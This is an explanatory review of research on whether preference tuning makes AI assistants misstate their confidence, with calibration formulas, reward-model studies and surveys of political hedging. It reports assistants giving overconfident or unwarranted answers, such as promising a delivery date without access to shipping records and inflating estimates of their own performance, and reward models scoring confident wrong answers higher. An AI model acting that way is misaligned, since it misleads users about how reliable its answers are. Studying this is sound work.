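# Does preference tuning distort how AI assistants express uncertainty on disputed factual claims?

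## How assistants are tuned and what it means to express uncertainty well

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text, which its developers have trained further to answer questions. Part of that training is preference tuning, in which people, or a model imitating them, compare several answers and developers train the assistant to produce the kind rated best. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People who judge answers respond to tone as well as content, so preference tuning could teach an assistant to sound more or less certain than the evidence warrants. Researchers disagree about whether it does, in which direction, and whether the effect differs between politically charged and neutral questions. The disagreement matters most for disputed empirical claims, which evidence could settle but on which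 experts, the public or both disagree.

### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, continues the text it is given and isn't trained to answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with governors, senators and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a fully trained assistant, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

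The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and developers train the base model to imitate them. Later work built on the recipe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Fine-tuning can affect a model's tone before any rater has compared two answers, because a model that learns from flat, assured answers will tend to write that way.

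Next, about 40 OpenAI contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and to save money OpenAI had only one contractor label most of them. The data therefore reflect the preferences of a small group following written instructions, with a fair amount of noise.

Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

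P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to choose either answer. A lead of 1 for A means raters choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. Raters choose between whole answers, so accuracy, length, friendliness and confidence all affect the same score. If raters consistently like a confident tone, confident answers, including false ones, score higher.

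In the last stage the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant towards higher-scoring text. Left unchecked, this would push the assistant into odd corners where the score is high and the answer is bad, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Lambert derives the best trade-off between reward and this penalty, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

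A hypothetical example shows how that can affect tone. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give an assured or a hesitant version of the same answer, and raters prefer the assured one 62% of the time, a score lead of about 0.5. With β at 1, the ideal tuned model gives the assured version 62% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, it does so more than 99% of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it can still turn a mild preference among raters into an assistant that almost always sounds assured.

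The mathematics does not determine the direction of that habit. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. They suspected their own instructions, which told raters to reward epistemic humility. Later evidence points the other way. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports reward models that give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of the answers' quality.

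Two variants of the recipe are common. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model, often one that judges answers against written principles. An AI judgement costs under a cent, while Lambert estimates that a human one costs a dollar or more. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI data are biased but not very noisy, so an AI judge's bias towards a particular tone would consistently shift the assistant towards that tone.

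By 2026, preference tuning is only one of several training stages. Developers also reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and many train specialist models and then merge their skills into a single model. This makes the evidence on tone harder to interpret, because a comparison between a base model and the finished assistant measures the combined effect of every stage. Isolating the effect of preference tuning requires comparing the same model just before and just after that stage.

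### Confidence in the model, in the wording and in the reader

"Confidence" can refer to three different things. Internal confidence is the probability the model assigns to a claim. Expressed confidence is how certain the wording of an answer makes the claim sound. The third is how strongly the reader believes the claim after reading the answer, which may match neither of the other two.

Users rarely see a model's internal confidence, so *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the model's wording has to convey its uncertainty. Researchers estimate internal confidence in several ways. For multiple-choice questions, they read off the probability the model gives each option. For open questions, they can ask the same thing many times and count how often the answers conflict, or show the model its own answer and read off the probability it gives to "true". These methods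 only approximate internal confidence, and the probabilities they yield can differ from how often the model is right.

Expressed confidence lies in the words. Linguists call a phrase that reports the speaker's own uncertainty a weakener, and one that reports certainty a strengthener. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, illustrate both with the capital of Mauritania:

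- Weakener: "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott."
- Strengthener: "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott."
- Plain statement, with neither: "It's Nouakchott."

Unlike weakeners, which give the reader at least a rough probability, weasel words avoid commitment without giving one. "Many experts say it's Nouakchott" sounds careful, but it leaves open how many experts say so, what the others think and how sure the speaker is.

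To put a number on wording, researchers use what they call decisiveness: the probability a reader would give to a claim on the strength of the language alone. In practice another language model usually does the rating. *MetaFaith* (2025) breaks an answer into its separate claims and compares the decisiveness of each with the model's internal confidence in it:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

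Its example is the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which makes the first claim flatly and the second tentatively. Suppose the model is 95% confident of both claims, but the wording conveys 95% confidence in the first and 55% in the second. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the sentence scores 0.8. A variant of this measure gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence, so that a model cannot score well just by being sure of nearly everything and always sounding sure. On that variant, a score of 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to internal confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the best current models between 0.5 and 0.7, not far above that level.

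More information about uncertainty is lost between the model and the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers with its ordinary explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When one correct and one incorrect answer from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of 2022, were compared at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the correct one about 75% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the correct one about 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the useful information in the model's probabilities about its own errors therefore didn't reach readers. Apart from wording, length also mattered, since longer explanations raised readers' confidence without making them any better at spotting mistakes. Other research studies how people interpret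 particular words such as "likely".

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of all the claims to which a well-calibrated speaker gives 80%, about 80% turn out to be true. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort claims into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

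expected calibration error = Σ (claims in bin / all claims) × |average confidence in bin − share true in bin|

A score of zero is perfect. Suppose an assistant answers five neutral questions and five political ones. It states 90% confidence in each neutral answer, and three of the five are true. It states 60% confidence in each political answer, and all five are true.

| Questions | Number | Stated confidence | Share true | Gap |
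|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 90% | 60% | 30 points too confident |
| Political | 5 | 60% | 100% | 40 points too cautious |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.35, which is very poor. Yet the assistant's average confidence was 75% and its average accuracy 80%, so anyone who looked only at the averages would call it slightly underconfident. The calibration error shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't include the sign of each gap, so an assistant that was overconfident everywhere could get the same score. To find out whether an assistant treats political claims differently, researchers have to score the two groups of claims separately and record whether the assistant was overconfident or underconfident on each.

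Good calibration is also not enough. An assistant that said it was 80% sure of every answer and was right 80% of the time would have a calibration error of zero, but its users could not tell which answers were more likely to be wrong.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, applied these measures to 30 open models. They asked each model to rate its confidence in its own answer from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the ratings correlated only weakly with internal confidence, averaging 0.135 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In paired comparisons, the calibration error of the stated ratings was 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for instruction-tuned ones. This sizeable difference is consistent with the suspicion that training after the base stage makes stated confidence less well calibrated. It does not show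 that preference tuning is the cause, because "instruction-tuned" covers all of that later training. The prompts also differed, since base models were given two worked examples and tuned models were given formatting instructions. The test used reading, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks, not politically disputed claims.

### Three kinds of disputed claim

Some claims are settled among experts but disputed in public. For example, climate scientists agree almost unanimously that human activity has caused most of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century, while large parts of the public in several countries do not. Other claims are disputed among the experts themselves. Economists still disagree about how a particular minimum wage, say 15 dollars an hour in a particular state, would affect employment, and their answers depend on local wages, the time span and the method of comparison.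 Some factual questions also involve values. Whether voter identification laws make elections fairer depends partly on questions that data can address, such as how many eligible people the laws keep from voting and how much fraud they prevent, but also on how to weigh those effects against each other, which is a value judgment.

A hedge describes how strong the evidence is, and that description can be wrong. Suppose the evidence supports human-caused warming at 99%, and an assistant writes that "some scientists believe humans may be contributing". A reader who takes that to mean 60% is 39 points too low. If the answer also gives the sceptical case equal space, it adds false balance, which means presenting a well-supported claim and its poorly supported rival as comparably credible. Public disagreement does not justify the hedge, because a poll showing that half the population doubts a finding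 measures opinion and provides very little evidence about whether the finding is true.

An assistant that says "a 15-dollar minimum wage will reduce employment in this state" presents one side of an active research dispute as fact. It would be more accurate to say that economists disagree and that the effect could be close to zero. The hedge should apply to the size of the employment effect, not to whether the law requires employers to pay the new rate, which is certain. When a question mixes facts and values, a good answer states each factual claim with the confidence its evidence supports and says openly that the rest depends on what one values.

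A count of weakeners therefore proves little by itself. A set of political questions may well include more open questions than a set of chemistry questions, so an assistant that hedges more on the political ones may be right to. Selective hedging is a fault when the assistant hedges more on political claims than on neutral claims with equally strong evidence. To show this, a study needs to compare pairs of political and neutral claims matched on evidence, and such studies are scarce.

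### What "distort" can mean

An assistant's expressed confidence can be wrong in three ways. It can differ from the model's internal confidence, so that the assistant sounds surer or less sure than its own probabilities warrant. It can differ from what the evidence supports. Or it can leave the reader believing something they shouldn't. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) sharply distinguishes matching wording to the model's confidence from matching it to the facts, and an answer can do the first without the second.

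A model might have 60% internal confidence in a claim that the evidence supports at 99%. "This is probably true" would accurately reflect the model's confidence but understate the evidence, while an unhedged statement would match the evidence but overstate the model's confidence. Neither wording guarantees that readers will have appropriate confidence in the claim, because those who distrust machines may discount both and those who trust them too much may accept both without question.

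Tuning can also shift an assistant's internal confidence along with its wording. If both move away from the evidence together, the assistant might still look faithful after training because its wording matches its confidence. Anyone who claims that preference tuning distorts expressions of uncertainty therefore has to state the standard they are using and compare the model before and after tuning.

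Researchers and critics hold four broad views. One is that tuning makes assistants too confident on every subject, because raters, and the reward models trained on their ratings, give higher scores to answers that sound sure. Another is that tuning makes assistants evasive on political subjects but leaves them confident on everything else. A third is that there is no general pattern, and an assistant's behaviour depends on the model, the strength of the evidence and the user. The fourth is that the distortion comes from developers' written rules and from accuracy tests that reward guessing, rather than from the raters.

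## The view that tuning makes assistants too confident on every subject

On this view, training turns raters' liking for assured answers into a habit that has little to do with politics and appears whether the question is about enzymes or immigration. DeVilling (2025) gives a sweeping version of the argument in *The Polite Liar*. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true, and DeVilling argues that RLHF produces it by design, because raters reward polish and helpfulness and mark down answers that admit ignorance. In one example, a user asks when a package will arrive, and the assistant answers that it should come within three to five business days, even though it has no access to shipping records.

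DeVilling adds that a perfectly calibrated model can still mislead users. For example, a model might have 70% internal confidence in each of 50 answers and get 35 of them right. If it words every answer as "The answer is X", a user who believes them all will be wrong 30% of the time. The essay contains no new data, so the case for the view depends on studies of what assistants write and what raters choose.

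### What raters and reward models preferred

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine assistants from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. Given only the question, the assistants nearly always replied with a plain statement. When the researchers told them to reason aloud, state a level of certainty, or both, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The wording carried some information, but answers that expressed certainty were still wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for those that expressed doubt and the 75% expected from guessing.

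To find the source of this confidence, the researchers compared models at different stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base and supervised fine-tuned models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, but the chat versions had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate their effects. The GPT-3 comparison can, but OpenAI trained those models for its own purposes, and any other changes it made between versions could also have affected the result.

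Next they tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with replies such as "I think it's", and recorded its scores. They also searched four preference datasets, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, for strengtheners and weakeners in the texts that raters had chosen and rejected.

| Wording | Average reward score | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
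|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Weakener | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

These results call for a small correction to the usual version of this view, because neither the raters nor the reward model rewarded professions of certainty. Strengtheners were slightly more common in rejected texts, and the reward model scored them more than three points below plain statements. Weakeners did worse on both measures. A model trained on such scores should learn to make plain statements without mentioning certainty at all. This would still mislead people if readers take a plain statement as a confident one, as Zhou and colleagues' experiments with users suggest.

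### How a score gap becomes a habit

The formula for the ideal tuned model, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales, shows how much a preference of this kind could matter. For two wordings of the same answer, the rescaling cancels out, which leaves a simple rule for the odds of a weakener against a plain statement:

new odds = old odds × exp(−gap / β)

The OpenAssistant scores differ by 4.03 − (−1.86) = 5.89. If β = 5 and the starting model uses the two wordings equally often, the odds of it using the weakener fall from 1 to exp(−5.89 / 5), or about 0.31. The weakener's share then falls from 50% to 0.31 / 1.31, or about 24%. If the starting model used the weakener one time in ten, its share would fall to about 3%. With β = 1 and even starting odds, it would fall to 0.3%.

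These numbers are only an illustration, because reward scales are arbitrary and how strict a given β is depends on the scale. The gap of 5.89 also looks too large. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it would mean that raters choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time. Each comparison in the four datasets supplies one chosen and one rejected text, so the shares in the table imply that raters rejected a text with a weakener only about 53% of the time.

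This preference against weakeners is very mild, as critics of the view can fairly point out, but a small β could still amplify it. A 53% loss rate corresponds to a score gap of about 0.12, and with β = 0.1 that gap also cuts the weakener's share from 50% to about 24%. Leng and colleagues began their RLHF runs with penalties of 0.05 for one model and 0.01 for another, which would make the ideal model use weakeners even less. In practice, however, the reward model would have to detect this small preference among much larger differences in quality.

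The 53% could also reflect differences in answer quality. Writers and models tend to hedge when they know less, so answers with weakeners may be worse on average, and raters may have rejected them for that reason. Zhou and colleagues counted markers in existing texts. They did not show raters two versions of the same answer that differed only in the hedge, which would have isolated a dislike of hedging.

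### Stated confidence before and after preference tuning

Leng and colleagues ran a similar comparison on reward models, using numbers instead of phrases. They took answers from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9". High confidence ran from 7 to 10 and low confidence from 0 to 3. When two copies of the same answer differed only in that line, the reward models consistently scored the copy with the high number higher, even when the answer was the worse of the original pair. When the better answer carried a low number and the worse answer a high one, the models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they had before the lines were added.

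This is better evidence of bias than the capital-city test, because the answers were complete and their content was identical. But the result depends partly on the prompts, which included an instruction to rate confidence. When the researchers removed that instruction, the preference for high confidence scores became weaker. Few ordinary conversations include such an instruction or a confidence score.

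They also compared two assistants just before and just after preference tuning. One was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tuned with RLHF, and the other was Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned with DPO. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. On a test of common-sense knowledge, the ratings were spread across the scale before tuning and bunched near the top afterwards. The same shift appeared on five other question sets, which covered school mathematics, counting, science, professional knowledge and common misconceptions. Since the models in each pair differed only in preference tuning, this fairly directly supports the claim that preference tuning raises stated confidence, at least in small models.

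It is less clear whether the tuning made the models worse calibrated. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF degraded calibration, but when they tested Llama 3 on six datasets, once with direct answers and once with written reasoning, the calibration error fell in nine of the twelve cases. For Mistral, a second model with 7 billion parameters, the error rose on five of the six datasets when the model answered directly, but by less than 0.02 each time.

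The two findings are compatible because calibration depends on accuracy as well as confidence. If a model is overconfident at every level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On school mathematics with written reasoning, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% after RLHF, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Adding accuracy and calibration error gives an average stated confidence of about 98.5% before tuning and 99.6% after. Calibration improved because accuracy rose much more than confidence did.

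The same results count against DeVilling's claim that truth plays no part in the reward. Llama 3's accuracy rose in ten of the twelve cases, so a reward model trained on preferences evidently favours correct answers to some extent, but it doesn't teach the assistant to sound less sure of wrong ones.

### What happens to the model's own probabilities

The suspicion that tuning harms calibration predates these studies and began with models' internal confidence. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it published calibration plots for the model before and after post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the finished model's did not. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites this result as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF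 damage calibration even when accuracy improves. The plots support the present view less than their fame suggests, because they measured the probabilities the model gave to answer letters, which users never see, and compared the start and end of post-training without isolating preference tuning.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, came closer to isolating the cause. They put each question to a model 50 times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They then compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Across more than 650 evaluations of other models, base models that gave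 short answers were nearly always well calibrated, while many tuned models were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why preference tuning may not preserve calibration. In pretraining, the penalty is larger the less probability a model gave to the text that actually came next. If the model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right 60% of the time, it can reduce that penalty by becoming less confident, so training pushes it to do so. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of penalty. Preference tuning instead trains the model to produce answers that score well, and nothing in that objective corrects a model that gives the favoured answer too often. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after preference tuning, though they note that it doesn't rule calibration out.

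Their data also include an exception to "every subject", because tuned models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through school mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right, but the models reached it in too small a share of their attempts to match that accuracy. Models of the same type were overconfident on competition-level problems.

The damage may be fairly shallow. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a quick experiment on an assistant trained with RLHF whose probabilities were badly off. The researchers divided the logarithms of the probabilities by 2.5 and rescaled the results to add up to 100%, a correction known as temperature adjustment. With two options, this turns a split of 95% to 5% into roughly 76% to 24%. The same setting largely repaired calibration on several separate tests, which would not have happened if tuning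 had scrambled which answers the model rated as doubtful. Tuning seems instead to have exaggerated every preference by a similar amount. The researchers warn, however, that heavier training might do damage that no such adjustment could undo.

### Tuned models can do better when asked

If tuned models still contain usable information about their own errors, prompting might elicit it. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Just Ask for Calibration* with five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They estimated each model's probabilities by sampling ten answers to a question, then compared these estimates with the number the model gave when asked how likely its answer was to be right.

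GPT-4's calibration error on trivia questions was 0.078 using the sampled probabilities and 0.024 using the stated number. Asking for a number helped less on harder material. The error fell from 0.219 to 0.201 on science questions, and from 0.445 to 0.350 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Asking for four candidate answers with a probability for each lowered the error to 0.056 on the science questions and 0.198 on TruthfulQA, perhaps because listing alternatives reduces overconfidence in models, as it does in people. On the science questions, however, both Claude models were worse calibrated when they stated a single number, and the results for the chat version of LLaMA-2 varied by measure.

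This result counts against the view that preference tuning leaves a model unable to express doubt. It is compatible with the narrower claim that tuning discourages an assistant from volunteering doubt, because all the better-calibrated numbers came from prompts that required them. Tian and colleagues did not ask the base models to state their confidence, so they can't say whether tuning made stated confidence better or worse. In the one before-and-after comparison they report, RLHF worsened the calibration of LLaMA-2 70B's own probabilities.

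More recent work suggests that models often retain information about whether their answers are right but don't reflect it in the confidence they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal activity while they answered and found one pattern that tracked, with good calibration, whether the answer was right, and another that tracked the confidence the model then stated. The two were almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, whether they are right or wrong.

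### Other ways that training could produce overconfidence

Raters may not be the only cause of overconfidence after post-training. *BaseCal* (2026) lists several explanations that researchers have proposed: a biased reward; overlap between the fine-tuning data and what the model had already seen in pretraining; preference collapse, in which the model puts nearly all its probability on one favoured answer; and the loss, during later training, of something the model had learned earlier. The paper also cites evidence that supervised instruction tuning alone can cause overconfidence, which seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that the supervised version of Mistral 7B stayed fairly well calibrated.

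The chat format itself may contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models when asked for their confidence, whatever chat formatting the prompts used. The researchers also showed models a question and an answer, presented either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written. The tuned models were significantly more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own. Raters' dislike of hedging would not by itself explain that difference. It suggests that some overconfidence comes from training a model to play an assistant that stands by its answers.

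Not every tuned model in Zhou and colleagues' study leaned towards certainty, either. Claude 2 used strengtheners and weakeners about equally, and two of the smaller models, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, used more weakeners than strengtheners. All the models had been through some kind of post-training, so if a general human dislike of hedging were the main cause, they should have moved in the same direction.

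### Recent models on neutral questions

Most of the experiments on the causes of overconfidence used models from 2023 or small open models, and the leading assistants have changed a lot since. On very hard questions, OpenAI's models became much less overconfident over a short period. Scale, a company that supplies training data and runs benchmarks, asked four OpenAI models to state their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

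| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 8.0% | 93% | 83% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% |

Between o1 and o3, accuracy rose by 12 points and stated confidence fell by 38, so the gap between them narrowed mainly because of the drop in confidence. Even so, o3's average confidence was almost 35 points above its accuracy.

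Results from 2026 vary widely between developers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested how AI agents from six laboratories answered questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top confidence band. Its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale and was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the test, but was mildly overconfident in a version that buried the relevant evidence.

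*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a model states and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). A model that claims 98% and is wrong is penalized 0.96, while one that claims 50% is penalized 0.25. Two models beat the human tester. Several had reasonable accuracy but scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

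Stated confidence can be informative even on problems nobody has solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave each a probability of success, and after an audit removed 13, it attempted the other 87. For a random pair of one conjecture it settled and one it did not, the model had given the settled one the higher probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That shows some ability to tell easier problems from harder ones, but it does not show whether the probabilities were too high.

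People are often overconfident too, so raters may not need to teach assistants overconfidence. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which people and four chatbots predicted how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and a drawing game like Pictionary. Both groups tended to overestimate their performance, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified about 14.

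Recent assistants vary in how well calibrated they are, and some are close to calibrated on neutral questions, although all have been through extensive post-training. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that preference tuning inevitably produces overconfidence. Defenders of the claim can reply that developers may have trained against a bias that preference tuning still produces. They can also point out that nearly all the recent figures come from requests for a numerical confidence level, which are weak evidence of how often assistants add "probably" unprompted.

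### The missing political comparison

The evidence that tuning makes assistants too confident on every subject comes almost entirely from trivia, school and professional exams, mathematics and science. None of these studies reports separate results for politically charged claims. TruthfulQA comes closest because it tests common misconceptions, and GPT-4's calibration was far worse on it than on trivia. But its designers chose questions to provoke false answers, so any model would look more overconfident on it than on an ordinary quiz, and common misconceptions are not necessarily political.

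The rater data have the same limitation, because the 53% loss rate for weakeners is an average over summaries, web questions and general requests for help. Raters could dislike a hedge about the boiling point of a solvent but welcome one about gun control, where a flat statement is likely to annoy someone. If political questions made up a small part of the data, the average would look the same even if this were happening. Evidence that raters penalise hedging in general therefore can't show that they penalise it on politics, or that the resulting assistant is as blunt there as elsewhere.

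## The view that tuning makes assistants evasive on political subjects and confident on others

On this view, reward models favour plain statements on average but hedged answers on subjects such as abortion or gun control, because raters disagree about those subjects. A firm answer about gun control annoys many raters, while one about a solvent's boiling point annoys almost none. Tuning therefore makes an assistant blunt about chemistry and evasive about politics, even without a special rule about politics.

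### How one reward could teach both habits

In an invented example of the mechanism, half the raters belong to Camp A and half to Camp B, and each rater sees a firm and a hedged version of the same answer. Camp A likes to hear the charged claim. The figures give the share of each camp that likes the answer.

| Claim and wording | Camp A | Camp B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged, firm | 90% | 30% | 60% |
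| Charged, hedged | 70% | 65% | 67.5% |
| Neutral, firm | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Neutral, hedged | 70% | 70% | 70% |

On the charged claim, hedging loses 20 points in Camp A but gains 35 in Camp B, for a net gain. On the neutral claim, it loses 15 points in both camps. A developer who rewards the more popular answer, regardless of the strength of the evidence, gets an assistant that hedges on the charged claim but not the neutral one.

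In preference tuning, raters usually choose between answers instead of approving each separately. If raters who like both versions or neither pick at random, the hedged version wins about 54% of comparisons on the charged claim, and the firm version wins 57.5% on the neutral one. These margins are small, but the formula for the ideal tuned model magnifies them. With β at 0.1 and even starting odds, the assistant would hedge on the charged claim about 82% of the time and answer the neutral one firmly about 95% of the time.

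The outcome also depends on who the raters are. If Camp A supplies more than about 64% of them, raters prefer the firm answer on the charged claim too. At 70%, the firm answer pleases 72% of raters on average and the hedged answer 68.5%. On an equally divisive claim that Camp B likes to hear, the firm answer would please 48% of the same raters and the hedged answer 66.5%. This assistant would plainly state the claims Camp A likes and hedge on those Camp B likes, even if the evidence for both were equally strong, so a lopsided pool of raters could make it evasive about one side's claims rather than about politics in general.

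### What users approve of in political answers

Surveys of users give some idea of the real approval rates, although the people surveyed are not the raters whose choices trained the assistants. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran one of the largest, collecting 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. When the researchers added a short instruction to be neutral, perceived slant fell, most of all among Republicans, and people were more satisfied.

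*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how the wording of answers changed when models were told to be neutral. An answer about the death penalty from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba favored abolition and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. The answer from a Google model with the neutrality instruction acknowledged uncertainty, included strong arguments for both sides and noted that American states remain divided. Neutral answers used words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides" more often. Users rated these answers higher in quality and were more likely to trust them.

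This fits the two-camp example, but the instruction changed more than the amount of hedging. It also added arguments that the original answers had left out, and users may have been rewarding those. Hall told Harrison that people may agree on the facts about the death penalty but disagree about which values matter most. He and his colleagues planned to test questions with clear factual answers next, and he thought an assistant that simply reported the facts might look biased. If so, raters would push assistants towards hedging on well-supported claims, as this view alleges.

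*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that can be compared directly with the invented ones. Its dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings from 7,434 Americans on 20 divisive issues. The researchers adapted 200 prompts from Reddit posts, with phrasing that ranged from neutral to highly charged, and collected the default answers of five assistants. They also had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write an answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side. Participants stated their own position on an issue, read one answer, and rated their approval, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

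| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The first three rows closely resemble the charged half of the example. A one-sided answer gets high approval from people on its side and low approval from the other side, while a balanced answer loses a little of the former and gains much more of the latter. Training on an equal mixture of these participants would favour balanced answers. The loss was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where approval among conservatives fell by 26% when a balanced answer replaced one that took their side.

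Participants rated answers to charged prompts significantly lower than answers to neutral prompts on the same issues, especially when the answers were the assistants' defaults. This does not show that hedging would raise these ratings, because Stray and colleagues do not report how firm and hedged answers compared at each level of charge.

Participants' written comments are more informative about hedging. A language model sorted them by the reasons participants gave. Of the comments on default answers that people liked, 30% praised the answer for acknowledging nuance, trade-offs or uncertainty, and 20% for taking a reasoned stance. One participant liked that Grok immediately stated its answer on gun control. People evidently want both nuance and a stance, and a rater who dislikes evasion may still dislike an overconfident claim.

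The complaints were much less evenly spread. Participants strongly disliked 14% of the one-sided answers, and 60% of their comments on these answers objected to one-sidedness, so about 8% of all one-sided answers drew that complaint. They strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers, and 10% of their comments on these answers objected to false balance, so about 0.4% of all balanced answers drew that complaint. An assistant trained on these reactions would learn to avoid taking sides but would learn almost nothing about false balance.

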